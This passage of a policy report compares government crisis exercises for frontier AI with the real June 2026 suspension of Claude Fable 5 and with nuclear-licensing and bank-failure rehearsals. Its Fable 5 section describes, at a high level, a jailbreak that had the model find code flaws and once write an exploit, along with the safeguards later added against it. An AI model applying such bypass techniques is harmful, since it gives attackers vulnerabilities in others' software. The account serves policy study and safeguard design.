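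The company's policies provide little of this information. In a September 2026 interview, OpenAI's Dean Ball said that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, though he wanted one and OpenAI was working on it (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). An exercise would show what OpenAI's staff do until that policy exists, but only to the people who attend.

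Officials who attended a drill might make the staff less candid. An engineer who would tell colleagues that the shutdown procedure takes six hours instead of one may say nothing in front of a regulator. The October 2026 practices recommend both drills and independent outside auditors, which suggests a compromise. An auditor could watch the drill, keep the company's technical secrets, and tell the government how long the shutdown took and which agencies the staff had expected to help.

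## A real intervention to compare with the exercises: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, an order from the American government led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, from all users three days after releasing it. A report of a jailbreak in the model reached the Treasury secretary on a Thursday, and Anthropic had shut off access by Friday night. Most of the published exercises had left out the decision about whether a company may keep a particular model on the market when the company says it is safe and officials doubt it.

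Those involved disagree about much of what happened. Most of the government's version comes from unnamed officials, and the only detailed technical account comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. The deadline was 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), so the framework did not yet exist when Anthropic released its new model a week after the signing.

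On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of what its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who were looking for flaws in their own systems.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say that the models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so it stood to lose from a suspension, which may have made the warning more convincing. White House officials asked the NSA for help. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026)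 reports that the NSA thought the model's guardrails could be removed.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a timeline for Friday 12 June, in Eastern Time. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without describing it. The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), almost three hours after the deadline in the source's account. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

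The table sets out the main points on which the two sides differ.

| Question | Administration officials | Anthropic, or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic have any warning? | Officials had talked to it for hours | The government had never suggested that it saw a threat |
| Had the government agreed to the release? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government explicitly approved it |
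| What evidence did officials have? | The NSA's review gave them "proof" | The government described only a narrow jailbreak, and only verbally |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would neither fix the fault nor withdraw the model | The finding did not justify a recall |

A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that no warning came before the deadline. The claim that Amodei refused comes from a post by David Sacks, a Trump adviser, which Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarises. Other officials gave a milder account in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). They said Amodei had asked for more time and information without committing to anything, and that Bessent had told him he was making a "bad decision". An official in a hurry may take a request for more time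 as a refusal.

Both accounts of the approval could also be true. Government testers may have told Anthropic that they had no objection without Bessent ever hearing about it. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the officials Amazon alerted had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations.

### How an order about foreigners affected everyone

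The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its account appears in Business Standard as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or making it available to any foreign person, wherever that person was. It threatened criminal and civil penalties. It gave no reason for the restriction but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes.

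If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its office, American export law can treat this as an export to France, known as a *deemed export*. The ban therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply was to switch off both models for everyone. Checking passports would not have fully solved the problem, because many people use a model through someone else's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools that might pass requests from foreign staff to the banned models. For example, an American insurer with one Canadian contractor could have breached the order without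 knowing it.

The officials had wanted Fable 5 off the market, and the order achieved this only because Anthropic could not identify which users were foreigners. If it had been able to, it could lawfully have kept serving Americans. Nationality has little to do with whether a safeguard works, so an American criminal could have gone on using the jailbreak. A Dutch hospital checking its own software would have lost access.

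Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. If officials believed this, concern about espionage would help explain why the order applied to foreigners, though they still had to explain why it covered Canadians.

The government most likely used export controls because they were available. It could not have used the executive order of 2 June, because the order's testing framework was voluntary and the order expressly did not authorise a licensing requirement for new models. But the order left every department's existing legal powers intact, so Lutnick could require a licence under a different law ten days later. Dasgupta (2026), in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*, identifies the rules as the Export Administration Regulations.

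The government had considered using export controls on AI models before. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export certain models whose weights are not public. In May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would drop it (WilmerHale, *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused*, 2025). The rule would have applied to every developer with a similar model. Greenberg Traurig calls the Fable 5 order the first known use of export controls against a single frontier model on national security grounds.

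### What the jailbreak showed

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. A model has to find flaws before it can fix them, and a list of flaws is useful to attackers as well as to the software's owner. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block many requests of this kind, even though most come from harmless users.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the flaws Fable 5 found as few, minor and already known. In a longer account on 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This is more serious, although Anthropic argues that it made little difference. The company repeated the work with other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same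 exploit.

The government's grounds are harder to examine. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, which alarmed the administration. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) describes the reported jailbreak as a way to give Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. The public knows the NSA's view only from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

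The NSA's reported judgment concerned Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic's retests covered the answers the model gave once someone had got past them. The safeguards might have been easy to remove even if the resulting answers were no better than an older model's. The dispute therefore depends on whether the same trick would have worked for tasks that only Mythos could do, such as combining several flaws into an attack on a well-defended network.

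Testers could settle whether the officials' concern was justified by giving the same difficult tasks to Mythos 5, the jailbroken Fable 5, and an older model. If the jailbroken Fable 5 did no better than the older model, the officials had overestimated the danger. If it came close to Mythos 5, they had good reason to worry, regardless of the results on the minor flaws described in Amazon's report. Anthropic states that the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only those flaws.

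Earlier testing doesn't decide the matter either. Anthropic says the American government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None found a *universal jailbreak*, which would open up a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable, so Amazon's finding is compatible with the earlier results, which could not have ruled out such a report.

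Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, later examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of safeguards that their secretary had considered too weak. But CAISI gave this opinion after the two sides had settled.

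Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale is based on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability and breadth. It might score higher on discoverability, because people could easily think of asking a model to fix code. Officials most concerned about how quickly a technique could spread might rate it more serious than Anthropic did.

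### The talks and the return of the models

Anthropic flew a senior technical team to Washington over the weekend, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Its staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Lutnick was travelling to the G7 summit in France with the president that week.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it was the more dangerous version. Lutnick wrote in a letter of 26 June that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use it (quoted in Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The sequence makes sense if officials mostly wanted to know who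 the users were. But it also suggests that the order need not have covered those users, because the reported jailbreak bypassed safeguards that Mythos 5 mostly lacked.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about coding and even basic biology.

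Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- It will give designated agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its own staff to help.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

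It is unclear how far these promises were conditions for lifting the restrictions. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the added safeguards as part of an agreement with the government, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work on standards for security assessments. Anthropic, however, presents its list as an extension of earlier cooperation. Sexton complains that the administration never explained why it had lifted the restrictions or what had made the model safe. Other developers therefore cannot tell what they would have to do to get a similar order lifted.

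### The case for acting fast, and the objections

Officials had a reasonable argument for not waiting. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If the jailbreak was as serious as the NSA apparently thought, each day of delay would have let attackers collect flaws they could still exploit after the model was withdrawn. Fable 5 also ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so the company could withdraw and later restore it. Officials would not have had this option with an open-weight model.

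The government had its own specialists check Amazon's claim before acting. According to officials, it had also asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. Anthropic had just launched the product and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it could not expect officials to accept its assurances without question.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials think there is a 5% chance that the jailbreak is serious, and that a serious jailbreak would do 1,000 units of damage a day. Suspending the model would do 20 units of harm a day to its users. The expected damage from leaving it available is 50 units a day, so officials should suspend it even though they think the report is probably wrong. If three days of testing reduce the chance to 1%, the expected damage falls to 10 units a day and they should restore the model. The argument supports a quick order that expires soon unless new evidence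 justifies extending it, and gives much less support to an order with no end date.

Critics object mainly to how the government decided. Anthropic says it supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also argues that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks. That argument is persuasive if the government's standard was that any jailbreak justifies a recall, but few other models would have been affected if the standard was a jailbreak that unlocks the abilities of Mythos. The letter gave no reasons, so nobody outside the government can tell which standard Lutnick used.

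Sexton suggests that the administration may have been punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sexton points out that GPT-5.5 faced no similar order, though he considers its capabilities similar. He bases this on a comparison of how well the two models write software, which is weak evidence of how dangerous they would be if attackers used them.

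Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but the officials' language suggests that trust mattered. One told Axios that "they screwed us", and another blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

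### The powers available since then

The voluntary framework was ready by 4 August 2026, when officials invited OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to discuss it. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The 30-day limit was a compromise. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to fall under the framework. As of 4 August, the White House had not published the framework and expected to keep the tests and the capability threshold classified, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026).

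This framework probably would not have prevented the Fable 5 dispute. The executive order directs agencies to measure how good a model is at hacking, but the dispute was about safeguards, and everyone already agreed that the underlying model was very good at hacking. Anthropic's promise to let agencies test its safeguards as well addresses the problem more directly, but it binds only Anthropic.

The government can still use export controls. Bove describes the continuing risk that it could switch off Anthropic's models as a threat to the company's plans to sell shares. Informal requests now carry more weight because developers know what may follow if they refuse.

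Congress could replace this arrangement with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model by emergency order. The table compares such an order with the letter of 12 June, using the bill and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

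| | Letter of 12 June | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Possible intelligence use by an adversary's military | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Reasons | None | A preliminary basis at first, then a written finding with facts |
| Warning | 90 minutes, according to a source at Anthropic | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close |
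| Who loses access | Foreign nationals | Whichever users or uses the order names |
| Duration | Until further notice | 45 days, then 90 days at a time with a fresh finding |
| Way out | Apply for a licence | Meet the conditions that the order has to state |
| Challenge | The letter itself explained only how to apply for a licence | A quick hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, then the federal courts |

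The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. It might not rule out another letter like Lutnick's, because a future secretary could cite espionage and use export controls again.

The bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one had happened. An earlier draft allowed 15 days, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The largest developers would also have to hire independent verification organisations, which are licensed private auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

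Neither limit would clearly have applied to Fable 5. The bill's list of critical safety incidents covers stolen weights, loss of control, actual catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers. A jailbreak that an outside company finds before it causes any harm is not on the list. Amazon could have sent a confidential report through a channel open to the public, but officials would not have had to read it. Jassy's phone call led to a government order in about a day.

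The bill is also unclear on Anthropic's main defence, that other models could do the same, and a legal dispute over this could outlast a 45-day order. The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is not publicly available, and GPT-5.5 was on public sale. But the bill separately exempts information that people can get from a source other than an AI model, which implies that information from a rival model might not count.

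Sexton's more basic objection is that the bill does not require anyone to decide, before a release, whether a model should reach the public. He wants mandatory vetting by CAISI or licensed auditors, and a CAISI budget of at least $100 million a year instead of $15 million. Mandatory vetting would have made someone responsible for the decision about Fable 5 before 9 June, though vetting can miss a jailbreak.

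Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July. On 17 September it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He also suggested that the House could vote on a combined package of AI bills in December.

### What an exercise could have exposed

Nobody can rerun that week with officials who had rehearsed it, so one case cannot show that an exercise would have changed the outcome. It can still show which problems players would probably have faced in an exercise about a jailbreak report on a fictional new model, held the week before Fable 5's launch.

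A tabletop exercise would probably have shown that nobody's approval was final. Anthropic believed it had the government's agreement, but the people who could stop the model had not given it. A player in Bessent's role would have asked who had tested the model, and a player from CAISI could have answered quickly. A lawyer reading the executive order would have noticed that testing was voluntary, but might have missed that the testers and the Treasury secretary were not in contact.

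An exercise would have been even more likely to reveal the problem with nationality. As soon as a player proposed a ban on foreign users, an engineer from the company could have explained that it would switch off the model for everyone. The players could then have deliberately chosen a full suspension or looked for something narrower, such as blocking requests about software flaws. This depends on having the engineer present. The developer was absent from the European exercises, so ministers could have issued the same order without learning its effect.

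A second turn could have raised the question of how to end the suspension. If the facilitator had announced that three days had passed and the company had trained a new classifier, the players would have needed a test of whether it was good enough. They might have realised that the original order should include the conditions for lifting the suspension. A careful drafter could have reached this conclusion without an exercise, but Lutnick's department had hours at most.

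An exercise would have been less useful for measuring speed. Anthropic removed the models less than five hours after receiving the letter, and only a drill or a real order could show how long that takes. The officials decided in about a day. Players might also decide quickly, but if they know the session ends at noon, their speed might not reflect how fast they would decide in reality.

On the technical question, a rehearsal could have prompted somebody to ask what other models could do with the same request. The NSA or CAISI could then have had comparison tests ready. But whoever wrote the scenario would have had to decide in advance how serious the invented jailbreak was, and players might have spent their time guessing the intended answer. The real officials had a report from a respected company, an alarming opinion from the NSA and a developer who disagreed, and they had no facilitator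 who knew who was right.

An invented company would also have had no history with the government. The officials who dealt with Amodei knew about the Pentagon dispute, and some felt that Anthropic had already wasted its last chance. Players without that history in mind might easily have given the company until Monday.

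## Rehearsed decisions in nuclear licensing and bank rescue

Nuclear and banking authorities have held exercises using drafts of real documents and players who hold the powers in question, both of which the AI exercises mostly lacked. In the United States, reactor developers wrote parts of licence applications and showed them to the regulator's staff. In Britain, the three authorities responsible for handling bank failures tested their own plans and discovered in 2004 that they had not worked out how to deal with an insolvent bank. They still had no law for dealing with one when customers began queuing outside Northern Rock in September 2007.

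### Four reactor developers write draft applications

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a *safety analysis report*, which describes the plant and argues that it is safe, much as a safety case does. The older rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs were unsure what to include. Two projects led by the utility Southern Company tried to resolve this. The Licensing Modernization Project produced a method for deciding which accidents and parts of a plant matter most. The Technology Inclusive Content of Application Project (TICAP) then drafted guidance on how to present the results.

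Under the method, a developer lists what could go wrong, estimates how often each event would happen and how much harm it would do, and plots the events on a chart. A line on the chart, the *frequency-consequence curve*, shows the most harm allowed for an event of a given frequency. The developer then identifies which safety functions must keep working, sorts the equipment into three classes, and checks that the plant has several layers of protection (*defence in depth*). The NRC had endorsed this method in a regulatory guide before the TICAP exercises, according to its *Potential Issues to be Discussed*.

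Both projects used tabletop exercises. The first project's tabletops tried out guidance the industry had already written, and its final report, *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors*, lists the public reports on them. TICAP's guidance was still a draft, so any trouble the developers had with it could lead directly to a revision. TICAP held four sessions in February and March 2021, and staff from the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory observed parts of them. Sebrosky (2021) passed on the observers' comments in *NRC Observations for Technology Inclusive Content of Application Project (TICAP) Tabletop Exercises*.

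| Date | Reactor | What the developer brought | What the observers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | X-energy's Xe-100, cooled by gas | A 20-page chapter on analyses and two pages on plant programmes | Any draft on how to classify equipment |
| 5 March | The Versatile Test Reactor, cooled by sodium | Draft text on defence in depth, safety functions and equipment | A summary showing that the layers of protection were adequate |
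| 24 March | Westinghouse's eVinci, a very small reactor | Three proposed design criteria | Any draft text at all |
| 31 March | TerraPower's molten chloride experiment | Draft text on the more common faults, and a comparison of design criteria | An analysis of rarer and more serious accidents |

The Westinghouse session was the least useful. The observers had no papers before or after it. They learned how complex a risk assessment can be even for a simple reactor, but could not tell whether the guidance would produce a usable report. The Versatile Test Reactor team used different colours for the guidance, its own text and its complaints about the guidance. The staff found this very helpful, and several of their most specific objections come from that session.

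### What the drafts exposed

One objection concerned which number to plot on the chart. The TICAP team's written guidance told developers to show the uncertainty in each estimate, up to the 95th percentile, the value they are 95% sure the true figure does not exceed. The test reactor's designers plotted averages instead. When somebody questioned this, the TICAP team answered that averages were correct. Emails the next day did not settle the matter, and it was still open when Sebrosky wrote in May.

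Suppose, using invented numbers, that the curve allows a radiation dose of 100 units for an accident of a certain frequency. The average estimate is 60 units and the 95th percentile is 150. The accident is acceptable if the guidance refers to the average and unacceptable if it refers to the 95th percentile. The imaginary AI developer in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which wants to show a risk below one in ten million a year, would likewise have to say whether that was its average estimate or a cautious one.

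A developer had to draw the chart, which revealed that the guidance team understood the rule about percentiles differently. A careful reader could have found the rule, but would not have learned of that difference.

The draft guidance also asked for an "Integrated DID Summary" (DID stands for defence in depth) without explaining what it should contain. The test reactor's designers doubted that they needed one, because the information was already elsewhere in their report. The staff saw this scattering as the problem, because a reviewer would have to collect the pieces and work out whether they met the criteria. Officials would face the same task with an AI safety case whose test results were spread over a dozen annexes, and they would probably have less time.

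Participants in X-energy's session were inconsistent about the status of documents that a safety analysis report incorporates by reference. The NRC regards these documents as part of the report, so a company has to follow a formal process to change them. Staff also asked for a definition of "affirmative safety case", although one stated purpose of the exercises was to provide examples of one.

### What changed in the guidance

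The TICAP team revised its guidance using what it learned from drafting the Xe-100 chapters. Later in May it answered the NRC staff's comments one by one in *Consolidated responses to NRC TICAP tabletop exercises* (2021), and the team and the staff discussed the harder questions at public workshops.

One of these was whether the safety analysis report should state how reliable particular equipment must be. The staff wanted these reliability targets included, but the industry's draft left them out. Sebrosky (2021) traced the dispute to the tabletops in a workshop summary of 14 May, and Oesterle (2021) still listed it for further discussion on 8 June. The industry's reluctance is understandable, because a company can change a target more easily in its own files than in its licence documents.

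The exercises did not produce complete agreement between the NRC staff and the industry. In January 2022, ten months after the last session, the NRC's *Preliminary List of Exceptions, Clarifications, and Additions to NEI 21-07, Revision 0-B* (2022) still listed points on which the staff wanted to depart from the industry's text or add to it. But the work did inform real decisions. NRC slides describe staff using templates based on the new framework to write their evaluations of two proposed plants, Kemmerer 1 and Long Mott.

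None of the four sessions rehearsed an approval decision, and the staff told the companies not to treat any remark about a design as an NRC review. The exercises tested whether one side could write a document that the other could use, which is necessary before a ruling but much easier than making one.

Developers may also learn to satisfy reviewers without making anything safer. The nuclear industry wrote the guidance and organised the sessions. In December 2025 it held tabletop walkthroughs with NRC staff on planned requests to raise the output of two plants, and the NEI's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* presents these in the context of an executive order to shorten reviews. A clearer application saves time on both sides, but it may also make a weak argument harder to spot, which is close to what critics of safety cases mean by false assurance. The NRC did at least publish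 its comments on the 2021 sessions, so outsiders can see what its staff objected to. CISA's page on its AI exercises includes nothing comparable.

### The British exercises before Northern Rock

Britain divided responsibility for financial stability among the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised the banks. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) describes the joint exercises the three held from 2004, with scenarios including a cyberattack, a flu pandemic and several financial crises.

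One of the first exercises concerned a major institution that had run short of cash. It did not directly test what to do with an insolvent bank, one that owed more than it owned, but the exercise report noted relatively undeveloped thinking about how the authorities would handle such a bank and which of them would do it. In 2005 the authorities concluded that the law in effect left them two choices, to let the bank fail or to bail it out, and that these would not be enough in a crisis.

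After further exercises in December 2006 and March 2007, they decided to develop a special procedure for failing banks, and in May they agreed to write a consultation document. On 14 September, Northern Rock, the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender, announced that it had received emergency support from the Bank of England, and customers withdrew £4.6 billion within a few days. The Treasury promised on 17 September to guarantee their deposits.

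The legal gap now limited the Treasury's options. British law treated a bank's depositors like any other company's creditors, so insolvency proceedings would have kept them from their savings for months. The Treasury and its advisers also feared that taxpayers would lose between £2 billion and £10 billion. The government could not take over the bank because no law allowed it and nobody had drafted one.

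Northern Rock could not be wound down quickly because it closed accounts by hand. It estimated that repaying everybody would take up to 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in a quarter of cases. An exercise about an invented bank would probably not have revealed this unless one of the players knew the real bank's systems. An exercise about an invented AI company would probably have missed Anthropic's inability to tell foreign users from Americans for the same reason.

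The queues had more to do with deposit protection. The compensation scheme covered only the first £2,000 in full, according to The Independent's *King*. Above that, savers bore part of any loss, an arrangement called *co-insurance*. The Independent quoted Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, as saying that those who queued had made a rational guess about how things might end. After the run, the government raised full protection to £35,000. In its *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee judged co-insurance discredited and called for a special regime for failing banks.

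The National Audit Office does not mention the £2,000 limit among the exercises' findings. The limit was public, so anyone could have found it in the rules. An exercise might have been more useful for showing the limit's effect, if someone playing an anxious customer with £20,000 in the bank had said what he would do on hearing the news.

A law on failing banks would therefore probably not have prevented the run. It might not have settled the bank's future much sooner either, because the Treasury preferred a private buyer and regarded public ownership as a fallback. But it would have given ministers an alternative when the sale went badly. Without it, they needed an emergency act before they could nationalise the bank on 22 February 2008, more than five months after the run began.

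### Why a known gap stayed open

The Treasury told its auditors that the economy was doing well and that other crisis planning had seemed more urgent. Its financial stability team consisted of one senior civil servant and 16 officials. Putting off the legislation can look sensible each time. If, for example, a major bank has a 2% chance of failing in any year, a one-year delay carries a small risk, but five in a row carry a risk of nearly 10% without anyone having to decide to accept it.

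Members of Parliament were harsher. Edward Leigh, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, said that the weakness had been evident since 2004 but "nothing much was done", according to UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). His committee called the Treasury's approach "leisurely", as Public Finance's *Treasury rapped over Northern Rock* reports. Ministers replied that work on the problem had begun, and the auditors' dates support this. Officials had studied the options and had started a project in early 2007, but the work moved far more slowly than the banks' troubles did.

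The exercise report had assigned the work jointly to the three authorities. The National Audit Office advised that later exercises have an action plan with target dates and regular checks on progress, which suggests that this work had lacked them. Disagreement among the authorities about who should be in charge also hindered the work. The 2004 exercise had raised the question of who would deal with an insolvent bank, and in 2008 the Bank and the FSA were still disputing which of them should decide that a bank was insolvent.

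The wish lists in RAND's AI reports do not oblige any department to act by a certain date. The British authorities were in roughly the same position in 2004.

The authorities handled the next British bank failure faster. On 27 September 2008 the FSA declared Bradford & Bingley, a mortgage bank, in default. Two days later another bank bought its deposits and branches, and the state took over the rest. The National Audit Office considers the new powers crucial to this speed. But the authorities had also been watching the company, and they had learned much from a year of dealing with Northern Rock, a real and costly crisis.

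### Checking the company's own figures

Legal powers did not help the Treasury judge the information Northern Rock gave it. In March 2008 the Treasury approved the bank's business plan, which assumed that house prices would fall by 5% that year and then stay level. Investors were already trading contracts on house prices that implied falls of 8% or more a year. Prices fell by 13.5% in 2008, and the bank's loss for the first half of the year was larger than the plan had projected even for a recession.

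The officials had less than six weeks between taking over the bank and a European deadline for the plan. They relied on the Bank of England and the FSA and did not commission their own examination of the mortgages. Northern Rock also stopped counting some late payments as arrears sooner than other lenders did, which made its loans look healthier. When it adopted the usual practice in May, its reported arrears rose significantly.

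A developer's capability evaluations can mislead officials in the same way. Knowing how other lenders counted arrears would have helped the Treasury as much as knowing more about Northern Rock. The auditors recommended that future exercises have officials try to validate a troubled company's information in the time they would really have. None of the published AI exercises seems to have included this task.

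### The 2014 exercise with the real office-holders

On 13 October 2014, American and British leaders met in Washington to rehearse the failure of a large international bank. *U.S. and UK to test big bank collapse in joint model run* (Palmer and Miedema, 2014) describes it as the first joint exercise of its kind. The players included US Treasury Secretary Jack Lew, Federal Reserve Chair Janet Yellen, British Chancellor George Osborne and Bank of England Governor Mark Carney, all in their own roles.

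The organisers used hypothetical banks. According to Private Banker International, the players were to go through the procedures for a large British bank with American operations, and then for a large American bank with a British presence. In one case, each country's authorities lead the rescue, and in the other they have to trust a foreign regulator to protect customers at home.

A stand-in can explain what the law allows the chancellor to do, but only the chancellor can say whether he would let American officials break up a bank with branches in London. An equivalent meeting on AI before June 2026 would have needed Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick themselves.

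It is hard to say how much the office-holders discovered. According to the official statement, which the Bank of England published, the discussion furthered their understanding of how each country would handle such a failure, but any host would say the same. Ministers may also be reluctant to admit in front of foreign colleagues that they are unsure of their powers. The 2004 exercise is better evidence on this point, because the authorities themselves reported that they had not settled who would act.

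Planning for the second meeting, held on 10 October 2016, began in late 2015, and staff held their own exercise first, according to the Bank of England's *U.S., European officials to hold planned coordination exercise on cross-border resolution planning* (2016). This order makes sense because staff can settle technical questions and leave senior officials the questions that only senior officials can answer. A third meeting, in April 2019, included officials from the European Banking Union, according to the FDIC (2019), the American agency that insures deposits.

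In 2015 a committee of MPs complained that the British authorities held too few war games about a general financial collapse. The Treasury replied that the MPs had looked at Whitehall procedures and missed the reforms made since the financial crisis, according to The Herald's *Key financial lessons not learned*.

### Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

NRC staff could tell a developer that it had plotted the wrong number because a document specified which number to plot. Officials reading an AI safety case have few such documents. For example, they have no settled standard for judging whether a developer's testers did enough if they spent three days trying to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. An AI drafting exercise would therefore uncover fewer unclear rules and more places where no rule exists. Finding these gaps would still be useful, but officials could not fill them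 by rewording a paragraph.

Officials also start with different legal powers. A reactor developer needs a licence to build, so the plant cannot open until the regulator decides, whereas an American AI company can release a model while officials are still deliberating. The ministers in 2014 rehearsed using powers they had gained in reforms after the financial crisis, but American officials in June 2026 had to use a power meant for export control. The European Commission can now restrict or recall a model, so its position is closer to that of the ministers.

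A failing bank also comes to the government for money. When the Bank of England lent to Northern Rock, it gained wide rights to information about the business and a say over any restructuring, but the developer of a popular model may need nothing from the state. A government can end a bank run by guaranteeing deposits, because the customers want their money, but it has no similar remedy once people have downloaded a dangerous open-weight model.

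Reactor designs change slowly enough for regulators to update their guidance in time. Fifteen months passed between an early TICAP report in October 2020 and the NRC's list of exceptions in January 2022, and the reactors had still not been built. The dispute over Claude Fable 5, from Amazon's phone call to the end of the export controls, lasted 19 days.

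## A worked exercise in which officials rule on a safety case

A limited search found no published exercise in which officials ruled on a frontier model's safety case or had to choose between a developer's test results and the government's. The FlowGPT exercises described by Shamir and colleagues come closest, but the ministers in them faced a misused model and had no safety case to read. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a game in which players representing the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government also responded to a crisis. *Safety cases at AISI* describes the UK AI Security Institute's plan to sketch safety cases for future models, which is practice in writing them but not in ruling on them. Agencies or companies may have rehearsed such rulings in private.

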